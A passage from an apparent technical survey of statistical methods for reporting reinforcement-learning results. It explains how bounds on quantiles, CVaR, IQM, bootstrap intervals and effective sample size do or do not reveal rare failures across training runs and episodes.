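Choosing the best of several candidates weakens the guarantee. Vincent and colleagues illustrate this with 100 identical controllers. Each controller gets a bound from its own rollouts, and the lowest bound is probably too low, because luck alone made it the lowest. If each of m bounds has an error rate of δ, the selected one may hold with a probability of only (1 − δ)^m. Computing each bound with the stricter error rate 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m) corrects for this.

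A test of the correction used a simulated robot hand that had to turn an egg of uncertain weight and friction, with 20 candidate plans and 30 rollouts of each. The bound on the selected plan was wrong more than the permitted 20% of the time without the correction, but stayed within that limit with it. Comparing training algorithms also takes more runs with the correction. An engineer who picks the best of five algorithms by its bound on the 90th percentile needs 44 runs of each instead of 29.

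The guarantee also assumes that the simulator matches the real conditions. Vincent and colleagues allow for a mismatch by bounding a higher quantile. If the probability of staying below any given cost could be up to 5 percentage points lower in reality than in simulation, the engineer must bound the 95th percentile in simulation to bound the 90th in reality, which raises the minimum from 29 rollouts to 59.

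All these guarantees apply to one fixed controller. The same formulas apply to a training algorithm if each sampled cost comes from a new, independent run, but 100 episodes from one run do not count as 100 samples.

### Why the mean and CVaR need a known cost limit

Bounding a quantile doesn't require knowing how bad the costs beyond it are. The mean and CVaR depend on those costs, so no finite number of runs can bound either from above without some prior knowledge of the tail.

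Vincent and colleagues explain that any claimed upper bound can be proved wrong by a distribution with a little probability placed far enough out. Suppose 99% of runs take 12 seconds and 1% take M seconds. Five runs will all take 12 seconds 95.1% of the time, and the sample then contains no information about M. If a method gives a finite upper bound on the mean from those five runs, such as 100 seconds, it gives the same bound whether M is 20 or a million. But if M is a million, the true mean is about 10,000 seconds and the CVaR of the worst 10% is about 100,000. The method would therefore be wrong at least 95% of the time, when it was supposed to be right 95% of the time.

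More runs don't remove the problem, because the worst cases could be even rarer and M even larger. The argument doesn't apply to quantiles, since the 99th percentile in this example is still 12 seconds however large M is.

Bahadur and Savage proved a general theorem of this kind in 1956. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) describes the usual workaround, which is to assume that every value lies in a known, finite interval. Suppose we know only that values can't be negative. If the mean were 10 seconds or less, a single run would take 200 seconds or more at most 5% of the time, so a single run that long is good evidence that the mean is above 10 seconds. No number of short runs is equally good evidence that the mean is low. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops tests for values known only to be non-negative, and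 notes that the 1956 result still applies when values are unrestricted.

When a cost limit is known, Vincent and colleagues bound the mean by altering the sample. They remove the cheapest share ε of the costs and replace it with the limit, where

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

and δ is the permitted error rate, here 0.05. The average of the altered sample is the upper bound.

The five walking-robot controllers had mean costs of 11, 11.5, 12, 12 and 18 seconds, and no cost could exceed 60. With five runs, ε is 0.55, so the method replaces the lowest 55% of the sample with 60 seconds. This gives a bound of 39.5 seconds on the mean cost over all possible runs, about three times the sample mean of 12.9. Hoeffding's inequality, an older and better-known method, gives 45.7. Most of each bound comes from the 60-second limit. If the limit were 600 seconds, the first bound would rise to 335.

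For the CVaR of the worst share s of runs, the same method requires ε to be no larger than s, which takes at least ln(1/δ) / (2s²) runs. That is 150 runs for the worst 10% and 600 for the worst 5%. With fewer runs, the bound is just the cost limit, which is known before training.

A cruder calculation needs only 59 runs. With 95% confidence, the highest cost among them is at least the 95th percentile, so the mean of the worst 10% is at most halfway between that cost and the limit. No method can give a bound below the limit at 95% confidence with fewer than 29 runs. If 10% of runs hit the limit, the true CVaR of the worst 10% equals the limit, but 28 runs would include no such case 5.2% of the time, and any bound below the limit would then be wrong. Bounds on the whole distribution, such as the one in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), can be tighter than the method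 above but also need at least 29 runs.

The limit on returns has to come from the task, not the data. DeepMind Control tasks have a fixed range of returns, which provides such a limit. Limits are hard to derive for the Gymnasium tasks, so Tanaka and Mahmood scaled their scores by the lowest and highest returns they had observed. That works for comparing spreads, but it doesn't guarantee a limit, because other runs could fall outside the observed range.

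Vincent and colleagues limited the cost by clipping it at each time step, so the bound applies only to the clipped cost. They describe their bounds on the mean and CVaR as somewhat loose, even with 100 rollouts and clipped costs, but their bounds on quantiles and failure rates as quite tight.

### Why the worst score gets worse with more runs

Papers sometimes report the worst run as a simple measure of reliability. Adding runs can only worsen the worst observed result or leave it unchanged, so this measure favors methods tested with fewer runs.

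If n + 1 runs are independent and come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the worst. The probability that the last run is worse than all the earlier ones is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), and exactly 1/(n + 1) if ties are impossible. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) uses the upper bound in one of its proofs. Without ties, the sixth run has a one-in-six chance of being worse than the first five, and the eleventh has a one-in-eleven chance of being worse than the first ten.

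Suppose two groups test the same algorithm, one with three runs and the other with ten. The probability that the worst of all 13 runs belongs to the larger group is 10/13, or 77%. Readers who compare the two worst cases will therefore usually conclude, wrongly, that the larger group tested a less reliable algorithm. With five runs against 50, the probability is 91%.

How much the worst observed cost rises with the number of runs depends on the distribution of costs. For normally distributed costs with a mean of 12 seconds and a standard deviation of 2, the worst cost averages 13.7 seconds in three runs, 14.3 in five, 15.1 in ten and 16.5 in 50. When some runs fail, the worst cost jumps once the sample includes a failure. If 30% of runs fail, a sample of three has a 66% chance of including at least one failure, and a sample of ten has a 97% chance.

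A fair comparison of worst costs needs equal numbers of runs. If one experiment has ten runs and the other five, an analyst can average the worst cost over every choice of five runs from the ten. For the ten costs from 8 to 40 seconds listed earlier, the worst of ten is 40 seconds, but the average worst of five is 28.2. This removes the bias from unequal numbers of runs, but the average is still noisy because the single cost of 40 contributes 20 of the 28.2 seconds.

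### An example with 50 seeds

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) has enough runs to support firmer conclusions. In one task, an agent moves around a small grid with several gene sites. If the agent visits three of the sites in a set order, one of them twice, a simulated patient switches into a lasting recovery. The researchers trained five algorithms with 50 seeds each and tested every controller on 50 episodes at regular intervals.

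They then counted the seeds whose controllers, by the end of training, triggered the recovery in most test episodes. All 50 seeds did so with their own method, TCIRL, which works out the hidden rule while it learns. The share was 68% for a DQN that sees the last four observations, 50% for a simpler algorithm without information about the rule, and 0% for a DQN that sees only the current observation.

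The 95% Wilson interval is 92.9% to 100% when all 50 seeds succeed and 0% to 7.1% when none does. The paper describes these as intervals for the probability that a new training seed would succeed, which is what someone about to retrain the controller needs to know. The sample size is therefore 50 seeds, even though the final test covered 2,500 episodes per algorithm.

With only five seeds, the four-observation DQN could have looked as reliable as TCIRL. It failed with 32% of seeds, so all five would have succeeded about 15% of the time. Even with 50 seeds, intermediate success rates remain uncertain. The same Wilson formula gives intervals of about 54% to 79% for the four-observation DQN and 37% to 63% for the algorithm that succeeded half the time, so the two overlap.

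Fifty seeds are enough for this task because the competing algorithms fail often and the aim is to show that TCIRL rarely does. They would be too few for a controller that must fail in fewer than 1% of runs, since a failure that occurs in 1% of runs has a 61% chance of not appearing in any of the 50.

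## Which summary statistics show the tail and which hide it?

A paper with five or ten training runs usually summarizes them with two numbers, one for typical performance and one for spread. Depending on which statistics the researchers choose, readers may not be able to tell that some runs failed.

Suppose an engineer trains the walking robot's controller ten times and records each run's mean crossing time in seconds. Eight controllers walk well, and two fall in most episodes. Sorted from best to worst, the costs are

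10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13, 13, 14, 50, 54

With half the budget, the engineer would have five of these runs. Of the 252 ways to pick five runs from the ten, 140 include exactly one failure, 56 include both, and 56 include neither. The table shows one sample with a failure (10, 11, 12, 13, 54) and one without (10, 11, 12, 13, 14).

| Measure | Question it answers | Ten runs | Five runs, one failure | Five runs, no failure |
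|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | What do runs cost on average? | 20.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| Standard error | How precise is that mean? | 5.4 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation | How far do runs lie from the mean? | 16.9 | 19.0 | 1.6 |
| Interquartile mean | What does a typical run cost? | 12.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Interquartile range | How wide is the middle half? | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5th-to-95th percentile range | How wide is the middle 90%? | 41.8 | 35.6 | 3.6 |
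| CVaR of the worst 20% | What do the worst runs cost on average? | 52.0 | 54.0 | 14.0 |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | The same, further out | 54.0 | 54.0 | 14.0 |
| Share of runs above 30 seconds | How many runs fail? | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Tolerance statement | What share of all possible runs lies between the best and worst observed? | at least 61% | at least 34% | at least 34% |

(Percentiles use the interpolation rule with position 1 + (n − 1)p. The last row holds with 95% confidence.)

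The two samples of five differ in one run but have the same interquartile mean and the same interquartile range, so a reader who sees only those two numbers can't tell that one run in five failed. In the last column, every measure makes the algorithm look reliable except the tolerance statement, under which up to two thirds of all runs could fall outside the observed range.

### Standard error and standard deviation

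The standard deviation of n costs with mean x̄ is

s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1))

and the standard error is s/√n. The standard error describes the precision of the mean, so it shrinks as runs accumulate, however much the runs differ. If the engineer made 1,000 runs and a fifth of them still failed, the standard deviation would stay near 16 seconds, but the standard error would fall to 0.5. A graph of the mean with a band of one standard error would then show 20 ± 0.5 seconds, a cost that no run came near.

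Tanaka and Mahmood object to papers that present such bands as if they measured the variation between runs. With ten runs, a band of one standard error on each side of the mean is about a 66% confidence interval, and a 95% interval based on Student's t distribution is 2.26 times as wide. For all ten runs, the 95% interval is 7.9 to 32.1 seconds. For the five runs with one failure, it is −3.6 to 43.6 seconds, which includes negative crossing times. For the five without a failure, it is 10 to 14 seconds, which excludes the ten-run mean of 20.

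The standard deviation doesn't shrink in this way, but readers tend to assume that most runs lie within one standard deviation of the mean. That works for a normal distribution. For the ten costs, the range is 3.1 to 36.9 seconds, which excludes both failed runs and extends far below the best run. Tanaka and Mahmood found the same problem in PPO's results on the pendulum task, where the range missed the peak formed by the 30% of runs that failed.

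A little algebra shows that this happens whenever failures are a minority. Suppose a share p of runs fail, each failure costs d seconds more than a success, and runs within each group are alike. The mean lies pd above the successes, so the failures lie (1 − p)d above the mean. The standard deviation is d√(p(1 − p)). Measured in standard deviations, the distance from the mean to the failures is therefore

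√((1 − p) / p)

This is above 1 for every p below 50%, and rarer failures lie further outside the band. It is 1.5 when 30% of runs fail, 2 when 20% fail, 4.4 when 5% fail and almost 10 when 1% fail.

With five runs, the standard deviation depends mostly on whether the sample happened to include a failure. It is 19.0 in one sample and 1.6 in the other.

### The interquartile mean

The interquartile mean, or IQM, is the average of the middle half of the scores. A quarter of ten runs is two and a half, so the calculation drops the two best and two worst runs and counts the next one at each end by half:

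(0.5 × 11 + 12 + 12 + 13 + 13 + 0.5 × 14) / 5 = 12.5

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended the interquartile mean (IQM) for comparing algorithms over a suite of tasks. They put the scores from all tasks on a common scale, pool them and average the middle half. With N runs on each of M tasks, the IQM averages about MN/2 scores.

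Agarwal and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean (IQM) to the mean partly because a few tasks can dominate the mean. On one Atari benchmark, two algorithms scored above 50 on a single game, on a scale where an average human scores 1. They also prefer it to the median, because an algorithm could score zero on nearly half of the games without changing its median. The median also needs many runs. They made 100 runs of several algorithms on each of 26 Atari games and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. The median was still quite uncertain with 50 runs per game, while the IQM had much narrower intervals. The median was also biased in small samples. For one algorithm, the median's expected value changed by 0.05 points between three runs and 100, compared with 0.006 for the IQM.

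These are good reasons to use the IQM for typical performance, but it can't be used to judge the tail. The IQM of the ten costs would still be 12.5 seconds if the two failed runs had costs of 15 or 60 seconds each. The size of the failures affects the IQM only when they make up more than a quarter of the sample.

Patterson and colleagues make this objection for experiments on a single task. They saw rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested. In Lunar Lander, where the goal is to land a spacecraft, some controllers flew away until the episode ended. In Cliff World, a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately every time. Trimming those runs hides failures that an engineer needs to know about. They do think the IQM makes sense across a collection of environments, some trivial and others nearly impossible.

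Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, show how much the IQM can leave out. They trained controllers to protect a simulated network of 50 computers and counted how many computers the attacker had compromised at each step. In one setting, 23 of 25 runs reached the best possible result of zero. The mean over all 25 runs was 1.36, so the other two must have averaged about 17 compromised computers. The IQM, the median and the interquartile range are all zero. The two failures raise the mean, but a mean of 1.36 looks like a slight weakness in every run.

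Agarwal and colleagues don't propose reporting the IQM alone. One of their companion measures is the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, where any score beyond the target counts as meeting it. For costs with a target g, the formula is

(1/n) Σ max(0, xᵢ − g)

With a target of 15 seconds, the gap is (35 + 39)/10 = 7.4 seconds for the ten runs, 7.8 seconds for the five runs with one failure, and zero for the five without. The gap is sensitive to failures, but differences among good runs don't affect it. Its value also depends on the chosen target.

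### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap interval estimates uncertainty by resampling. The analyst draws n runs at random from the n observed ones, allowing repeats, and recomputes the statistic. The analyst does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The method doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution, but it treats the sample as a stand-in for all possible runs.

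Agarwal and colleagues measured how often these 95% intervals contain the true value, a proportion known as coverage. They made 200 runs per game with DER, a variant of Rainbow, treated the results from all 200 as the truth, and drew 10,000 small sets of runs to test the intervals. For the median and IQM over all 26 games, coverage was good with ten runs per game, but the intervals were too narrow with three. For the mean score on a single game, they recommend at least 20 to 30 runs, though on many games coverage was still below 95% with 30.

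With three runs on one task, the 95% bootstrap interval for the mean contains the true mean too rarely. The interval extends only from the lowest cost to the highest, because a resample consists of the lowest cost three times with a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%, and likewise for the highest, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end. If the distribution is symmetric, its mean is also its median, and all three runs fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval has 75% coverage. Coverage is worse when some runs fail. If 20% of runs fail, all three succeed 51% of the time, and the interval then lies entirely below the true mean.

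Pooling helps because ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores. But the resulting interval describes the whole benchmark and can't be relied on for any one game.

Patterson and colleagues show that when a small sample misses the failures, confidence intervals for the mean can be too optimistic. They drew ten runs of DQN on Puddle World from a set in which about 5% of runs did very badly. All ten runs were good, which happens 60% of the time. Four kinds of interval, including the bootstrap, missed the mean estimated from 250 runs. An interval based on Bernstein's inequality, which makes weaker assumptions, contained it, but it is so wide that detecting a difference between DQN and another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

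They found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this example. That is a lenient standard for judging the tail, because if 5% of runs fail, a set of 20 would contain no failures 36% of the time.

Resampling can't produce a value worse than the worst one observed. For the five runs without a failure, a bootstrap interval for the 95th percentile, the maximum or CVaR therefore can't extend past 14 seconds.

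### Performance profiles

A performance profile is a curve that gives, for each score, the share of runs beyond it. For costs on a single task, its height at x is

(number of runs with a cost above x) / n

The curve for the ten runs starts at 100%, falls to 20% at 14 seconds, stays there until 50 seconds, and reaches zero at 54. The flat stretch is at 20% because two of the ten runs failed, and its length shows how far their costs are from those of the other runs. An engineer can also read any percentile from the curve, and the area under it is the mean cost.

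Agarwal and colleagues recommend profiles because tables of means and standard deviations become unreadable for more than a few tasks. A profile is an unbiased estimate of the underlying curve at each point, even with few runs. One extreme run can change the profile's height at any point by at most 1/n, or 1/MN when the profile pools M tasks.

Pooling results across tasks can hide whether an algorithm fails unpredictably or only on certain tasks, though. Suppose one algorithm fails in a fifth of its runs on each of five tasks, while another always fails on one task and never on the other four. Their pooled profiles can be identical, although only the first algorithm is unpredictable from run to run. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore think the pooled profile is the wrong tool for studying variation within a task. Separate profiles for each task would show the difference, but they tested two algorithms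 on 59 tasks and would have needed more than 100 curves.

With five runs, the curve falls in steps of 20 percentage points, so it can't show the true rate of a failure that occurs less than 20% of the time. The estimated failure rate is also imprecise. Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 4% or as high as 51%, with 95% confidence in each bound.

### CVaR and the interquartile range across runs

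Chan and colleagues proposed reliability measures that separate dispersion, the width of a distribution, from risk, the severity of its bad tail. They measure dispersion by the interquartile range, the distance from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and risk by CVaR. They apply both measures across runs, across rollouts, and over time within a run. Within a run, dispersion is the interquartile range of the changes from one evaluation to the next, taken within a sliding window. They measure risk within a run in two ways. The CVaR of those changes captures sudden drops, while the CVaR of the drawdown, the amount by which performance has fallen below its earlier peak, also captures slow declines. An algorithm can therefore have consistent final scores and still score poorly on stability during training.

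Chan and colleagues ran each algorithm 30 times on simulated robot tasks. During training, SAC and TD3 had similar median performance, but SAC was more reliable on every measure. After training, both had the best medians but relatively poor reliability.

Like the IQM, the interquartile range misses failures confined to the worst quarter of runs. It is only 2.5 seconds for the ten runs because the failures lie outside the middle half. It would detect PPO's 30% failure rate on the pendulum task but not a 20% failure rate. For this reason, Chan and colleagues treat measures of dispersion and measures of the tail as complementary, and a paper that reports only dispersion across runs leaves out the tail.

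Bates and colleagues applied these measures to cyber defence, with 25 training runs and 1,000 evaluation episodes for each finished controller. They report the worst 5% of results across episodes, which gives 50 episodes per controller, a reasonable number to average. The worst 5% of the 25 training runs would have been only 1.25 runs, too few to average.

Bates and colleagues' results on MiniCAGE, a simulated company network, show why an average should be reported with a tail measure. Controllers trained with a simple reward for keeping the network clean had 1.29 compromised computers on average, compared with 1.41 for the standard reward, which combines many penalties. In the worst 5%, the simple reward did worse, with 3.11 compromised computers compared with 2.02 for the standard one. On a second simulator, the simple reward was better on both measures. Bates and colleagues recommend reporting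 CVaR for the finished controllers and dispersion across training runs.

Their own measure of dispersion can make less reliable training look more consistent. To compare results across different reward scales, they subtract the mean μ from each run's score, divide by σ, and take the interquartile range of the result. A smaller value is supposed to mean more consistent training. If σ is the standard deviation of the same runs, which is the natural reading, a failed run increases σ but hardly changes the interquartile range of the raw scores, so the measure gets smaller. In the invented data, it is 1.26 for the five runs without a failure and 0.11 for the five with one. Dividing by the task's known range of scores instead of σ would avoid this.

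CVaR also works poorly with few runs. With five runs, CVaR over the worst fifth, or any smaller share, is just the result of the worst run. This applies to the Atari results that Chan and colleagues also analysed, which have five runs per game.

The estimate is also too optimistic on average. Suppose the ten costs were the whole population. The CVaR of its worst 20% is 52 seconds. The corresponding estimate from five runs is the highest of the five, and its average over all 252 possible samples is 43.9. This bias isn't peculiar to the example. The CVaR of the worst share s can be written as the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

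t + E[max(0, X − t)] / s

With a sample, the calculation replaces the expected value with a sample average and uses the threshold that minimizes the total for that sample. For any threshold fixed in advance, the sample total would be right on average. Choosing the minimizing threshold after seeing the data can only lower that total.

### The 5th-to-95th percentile range or a tolerance interval

Tanaka and Mahmood propose the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles as the main measure of variation between runs. To compare tasks, they divide it by the range of possible scores:

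(95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (maximum − minimum)

If crossing times can lie between 0 and 60 seconds, the result for the ten runs is 41.8/60, or about 70%. The central 90% range catches failing groups that the interquartile range misses, and a single freak run among 100 can't change it much. The choice of 90% has no theoretical basis.

With few runs, the outer percentiles are mostly products of the interpolation rule. The rule puts the 95th percentile of five costs at position 4.8, so the estimate is

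0.2 × (second-worst cost) + 0.8 × (worst cost)

For the five runs with one failure, this gives 45.8 seconds, which falls in the gap between the successes and the failure. With up to 20 runs, the estimate always lies between the two worst costs.

Small samples also make the estimated range too narrow on average, even without a failing group. For normally distributed costs with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the true distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 6.6 seconds, but the average estimate is 4.1 seconds from five runs and 5.2 from ten. An algorithm can therefore look more consistent than another just because its developers trained it fewer times.

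Patterson and colleagues prefer a tolerance interval, which accounts for the sample size. It contains at least a stated share β of all possible runs with a stated confidence. The usual method starts from the outer percentiles of the sample and widens the interval when there are few runs. The order-statistic bound is the one-sided version.

The widest interval available without assumptions about the distribution goes from the best observed run to the worst. It contains at least a share β of all runs with probability

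1 − nβ^(n−1) + (n − 1)β^n

when costs vary continuously. This equals the probability that at least two of n runs would land in a region that holds a share 1 − β of the distribution. For β = 0.9, it first reaches 95% at 46 runs. With ten runs it is 26%, and with five it is 8%. The interval from 10 to 54 seconds therefore can't serve as a 90% tolerance interval at the usual confidence. The most an engineer can claim from ten runs is that the interval contains at least 61% of all runs. From five runs, the claim drops to 34%, whether the worst of them cost 14 seconds or 54.

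Assuming a normal distribution would allow a 90% interval from ten runs, but the interval would be misleading here. It would run from −28 to 68 seconds, about 2.8 standard deviations on each side of the mean, although a crossing can only take between 0 and 60 seconds.

Tanaka and Mahmood accept that tolerance intervals are rigorous but think the added complexity makes results harder to interpret and may be unnecessary for describing variation. The choice matters little with their 100 runs per task. A 90% tolerance interval could extend from the third-lowest cost to the second-highest, while the plain range extends from about the sixth-lowest to the sixth-highest.

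They also acknowledge that their method's accuracy depends on the number of runs, which makes it less suitable when each run is very expensive. They argue that even with five runs, the range represents the observed spread more faithfully than the standard deviation does. That is true, but an engineer usually wants to know about future runs. The tolerance calculation shows that the five runs without a failure are too small a sample, because it can't produce a 90% interval from them. Their plain range of 3.6 seconds doesn't reveal this. With fewer than 46 runs, a readable and honest summary is to list every run's result and state the share of future runs expected to fall within the range of those results.

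### Learning curves

Most papers also plot performance during training, usually as an average over runs at each step with a shaded band. If the runs split into two groups, the average matches neither. For example, if eight runs settle near 12 seconds and two stay near 52, the mean curve levels off near 20, and a reader may conclude that every controller learned to walk slowly.

Percentiles computed separately at each step have a related weakness, because the points on one curve can come from different runs. Two runs that collapse at different times may never show up at the same step. Patterson and colleagues plotted the median run of DQN on Mountain Car and found that it fluctuated far more than the average curve.

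Tanaka and Mahmood instead rank whole runs by average score and draw the ones at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles in bold, with all the others faint behind them. In one of their examples, TD-MPC2 has to balance a pole and is rewarded only while the pole stays close to upright. The bold 5th-percentile curve shows a failure, whereas the standard-error bands are barely visible with 100 runs. With only five runs, the 5th-percentile curve is just the worst run, but the graph still shows all the data.

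Some papers score each run by its best evaluation during training, which hides any later collapse. Agarwal and colleagues found that one Atari algorithm, CURL, appeared better than another, DER, partly because CURL's published scores used the best of ten evaluations. When they scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published results.

### When more seeds widen the interval

An interval for the mean should become narrower as runs accumulate. In *CRAX*, however, the 95% interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three on the two tasks where the first three runs happened to have similar scores. These tasks were Reacher Reach, in which a two-jointed arm has to reach a target without touching hazards, and Point Push, in which a simple robot pushes a block to a goal.

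The later runs must have differed a lot from the first three. For the same standard deviation, an interval from three runs is 2.6 times as wide as one from 20, or 5.3 times as wide if it uses Student's t. The interval widened with more runs, so the standard deviation must have grown by more than that factor, although a fall in the mean could explain part of the change because *CRAX* expresses widths as percentages of the mean.

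The ten invented runs behave in the same way. Three of them chosen at random include no failure 47% of the time. If those three take 11, 12 and 13 seconds, the 95% interval extends 2.5 seconds on each side of the mean. With all ten runs, it extends 12.1 seconds. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore weak evidence of consistency, and nothing in the interval shows that the sample missed the failures.

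The worst observed score has a similar weakness when readers treat it as a guaranteed minimum. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested language models that collect and clean data from an unreliable source. The models were already trained, and each seed changed the faults they encountered, so the scores varied between episodes, not training runs. On a scale where 1 is the best score, GPT-4o ranked fifth of eight by its mean but had a worst score of 0, while Claude-Haiku-4.5 never scored below 0.787. Zhang and colleagues argue that the worst case across seeds is what matters to whoever has to step in when an agent fails.

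GPT-4o's minimum score was zero, so we know it can fail completely on this task. Claude-Haiku-4.5's minimum of 0.787 is only the lowest score on the seeds tested, so how much we can trust it as a lower bound depends on the number of seeds.

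## Does a bad result come from the training run or from the episode?

Engineers usually test each finished controller on many episodes. Five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each, for example, give 5,000 costs. A very high cost could mean that training produced a bad controller, or that a good controller had a bad episode. An engineer who pools all the costs in one list can't tell which.

### Two ways to get the same pooled tail

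Suppose the walking robot crosses in exactly 12 seconds whenever it doesn't fall, and a fall counts as 60 seconds. In one experiment, four controllers never fall and the fifth falls in 30% of its episodes. In another, each of the five controllers falls in 6% of its episodes. Both experiments have 300 falls in 5,000 episodes.

| Measure | One bad controller | Rare falls by every controller |
|---|---|---|
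| Falls per 1,000 episodes, by run | 0, 0, 0, 0, 300 | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 |
| Pooled mean cost | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Pooled 95th percentile | 60 | 60 |
| Pooled CVaR of the worst 10% | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| Average of the five runs' own CVaRs | 21.6 | 40.8 |
| Variance between runs | 33 | 0 |
| Average variance within runs | 97 | 130 |

(The variances treat the five controllers as the whole population.)

The pooled measures are identical in both cases, but the remedies differ. If only one controller is bad, the engineer can discard it and use any of the others. If every controller falls occasionally, choosing between them doesn't help, and the engineer has to find out what causes the falls.

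The last two rows split the total variance of about 130 into two parts:

total variance = variance of the run means (σ_B²) + average variance within runs (σ_W²)

Even with one bad controller, about three quarters of the variance is within runs, because that controller crosses safely 70% of the time. So finding that little of the variance is between runs is weak evidence that all the controllers are alike. The number of falls in each run shows much more clearly that one controller is worse.

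The split also depends on what researchers measure. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained 60 small agents to find and pick up a ball in a grid world, 30 with each of two network designs. Each agent then repeated its tests three times with its weights fixed, which separates luck in the episodes from real differences between agents. Detecting a 10-point difference in the final success rate takes about ten seeds per design. A common alternative measure is a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent learned the task, based on whether its success rate passed a threshold during training. Episode luck caused 76% of the variation in that verdict, and detecting the same difference would take about a hundred seeds.

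The computer-use agents in *Teach it to stop, not just to click* are at the other extreme. Each finished agent gave the same result every time it was tested, so all the variation came from training and its data, and repeating the tests would have added no information.

Low variance between runs can mean that every run failed, as *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) notes in its comparison of SAC variants.

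### Why 5,000 episodes can be worth only 50

Episodes from one controller share whatever that controller learned, so they aren't independent draws from the results of the training method. With k runs of m episodes each, the variance of the overall mean is

σ_B²/k + σ_W²/(km)

More episodes per run shrink only the second term. Let N = km be the total number of episodes, and let ρ be the share of the total variance that lies between runs, σ_B²/(σ_B² + σ_W²). The variance of the mean is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for N independent episodes, so the effective sample size is

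N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For N = 5,000, m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 5,000/100.9, or about 50 independent episodes. Testing each of the five runs for a million episodes would not raise it above 50, because the limit is k/ρ = 5/0.1. Ten runs of 100 episodes each would be equivalent to about 92 independent episodes, almost twice as many, with a fifth of the testing. If ρ were 0.5, the original 5,000 episodes would be equivalent to about ten independent episodes.

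Five runs are too few to estimate ρ well. If the run means follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for σ_B runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times its estimate. The effective sample size is more useful for planning an experiment than for calculating a confidence interval afterwards. An interval for the mean should use the five run means and Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom.

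To estimate σ_B², an analyst subtracts σ_W²/m, the part due to episode luck, from the variance of the run means. The subtraction matters when m is small. If the true success rate is 50%, the success rate measured over 50 episodes has a variance of 0.005 from luck alone. *Beyond Success Rates* reports seed variances of similar size, from 0.001 to 0.006, so episode luck could account for some of that variation, depending on the number of test episodes.

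The effective sample size formula also holds only if each run faces its own random episodes. Often every controller faces the same set, such as the 64 test maps in Reveron-Fonseca's experiment. That makes comparisons fairer, but if the maps are unusually hard, they are hard for every run. For claims about new maps, Reveron-Fonseca therefore adds to the variance a term equal to the variance between maps divided by the number of maps. Extra runs can't reduce this term.

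### Why the tail needs its own calculation

Estimating a tail quantile depends on whether each episode exceeds a threshold, and that yes-or-no variable has its own ρ. An effective sample size of 50 for the mean therefore doesn't imply 50 independent observations of the tail. If controllers walk at different speeds but all fall equally often, ρ is large for the mean cost and zero for falls. If they instead walk at the same speed but only one falls, much of the variation in falls is between runs.

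Suppose 20% of training runs produce a controller that falls in 5% of its episodes, and the other 80% produce one that never falls. The overall rate of falls is 1%. With five runs, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of the controllers ever falls, so 5,000 test episodes would contain no falls. If each episode independently had a 1% chance of a fall, the chance of seeing none in 5,000 would be practically zero.

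An engineer who treated the 5,000 clean episodes as independent would calculate an upper bound of 3/5,000, or 0.06%, on the rate of falls. The true rate is 17 times that bound. Without further assumptions, the 95% bound for a newly trained controller is 45%, the same as for any five runs without a failure, because up to 45% of runs might produce controllers that always fall.

An analyst can calculate one CVaR from the pooled episodes, or calculate it for each run and average the results. In the table above, the pooled CVaR is the same in both cases, but the average is 21.6 seconds with one bad controller and 40.8 seconds with rare falls by every controller. If every run has the same number of episodes, the average can never be higher than the pooled CVaR, because pooling selects the worst episodes from any run, while averaging also includes the worst episodes of the good controllers. A report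 should specify which value it gives.

### Resampling runs first and episodes second

The bootstrap can account for variation both between runs and between episodes within a run. For each resample, the analyst draws five runs with replacement, then 1,000 episodes with replacement from each chosen run.

When only one controller is bad, a third of the resamples leave out its run. The pooled 95th percentile is 12 seconds in those resamples and 60 seconds in the others, so the 95% interval is 12 to 60 seconds. When every controller falls occasionally, nearly every resample gives 60 seconds. Resampling the 5,000 episodes as a single pool would give 60 seconds in both experiments and hide that the first result depends on one run.

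The method is still weak with five runs because it can only resample the controllers the engineer trained, which gives just 126 different sets of five, ignoring order. When each run has many episodes, the method's interval for a mean is about 63% as wide as the Student's t interval and would contain the true value roughly 85% of the time instead of 95%, even if run means were normally distributed.

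With few episodes per run, the second step also counts chance variation between episodes twice, because the observed differences between runs already include it. Reveron-Fonseca avoids this by resampling only the seeds and keeping each seed's episodes together.

### Tail costs in navigation and locomotion

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured episode tails for many safe reinforcement learning controllers, usually with three training runs per result. Such a controller should earn a high return while keeping a separate safety cost within a budget. In their tasks, which come from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, the cost counts safety violations over an episode of up to 1,000 steps, and the budget is 25.

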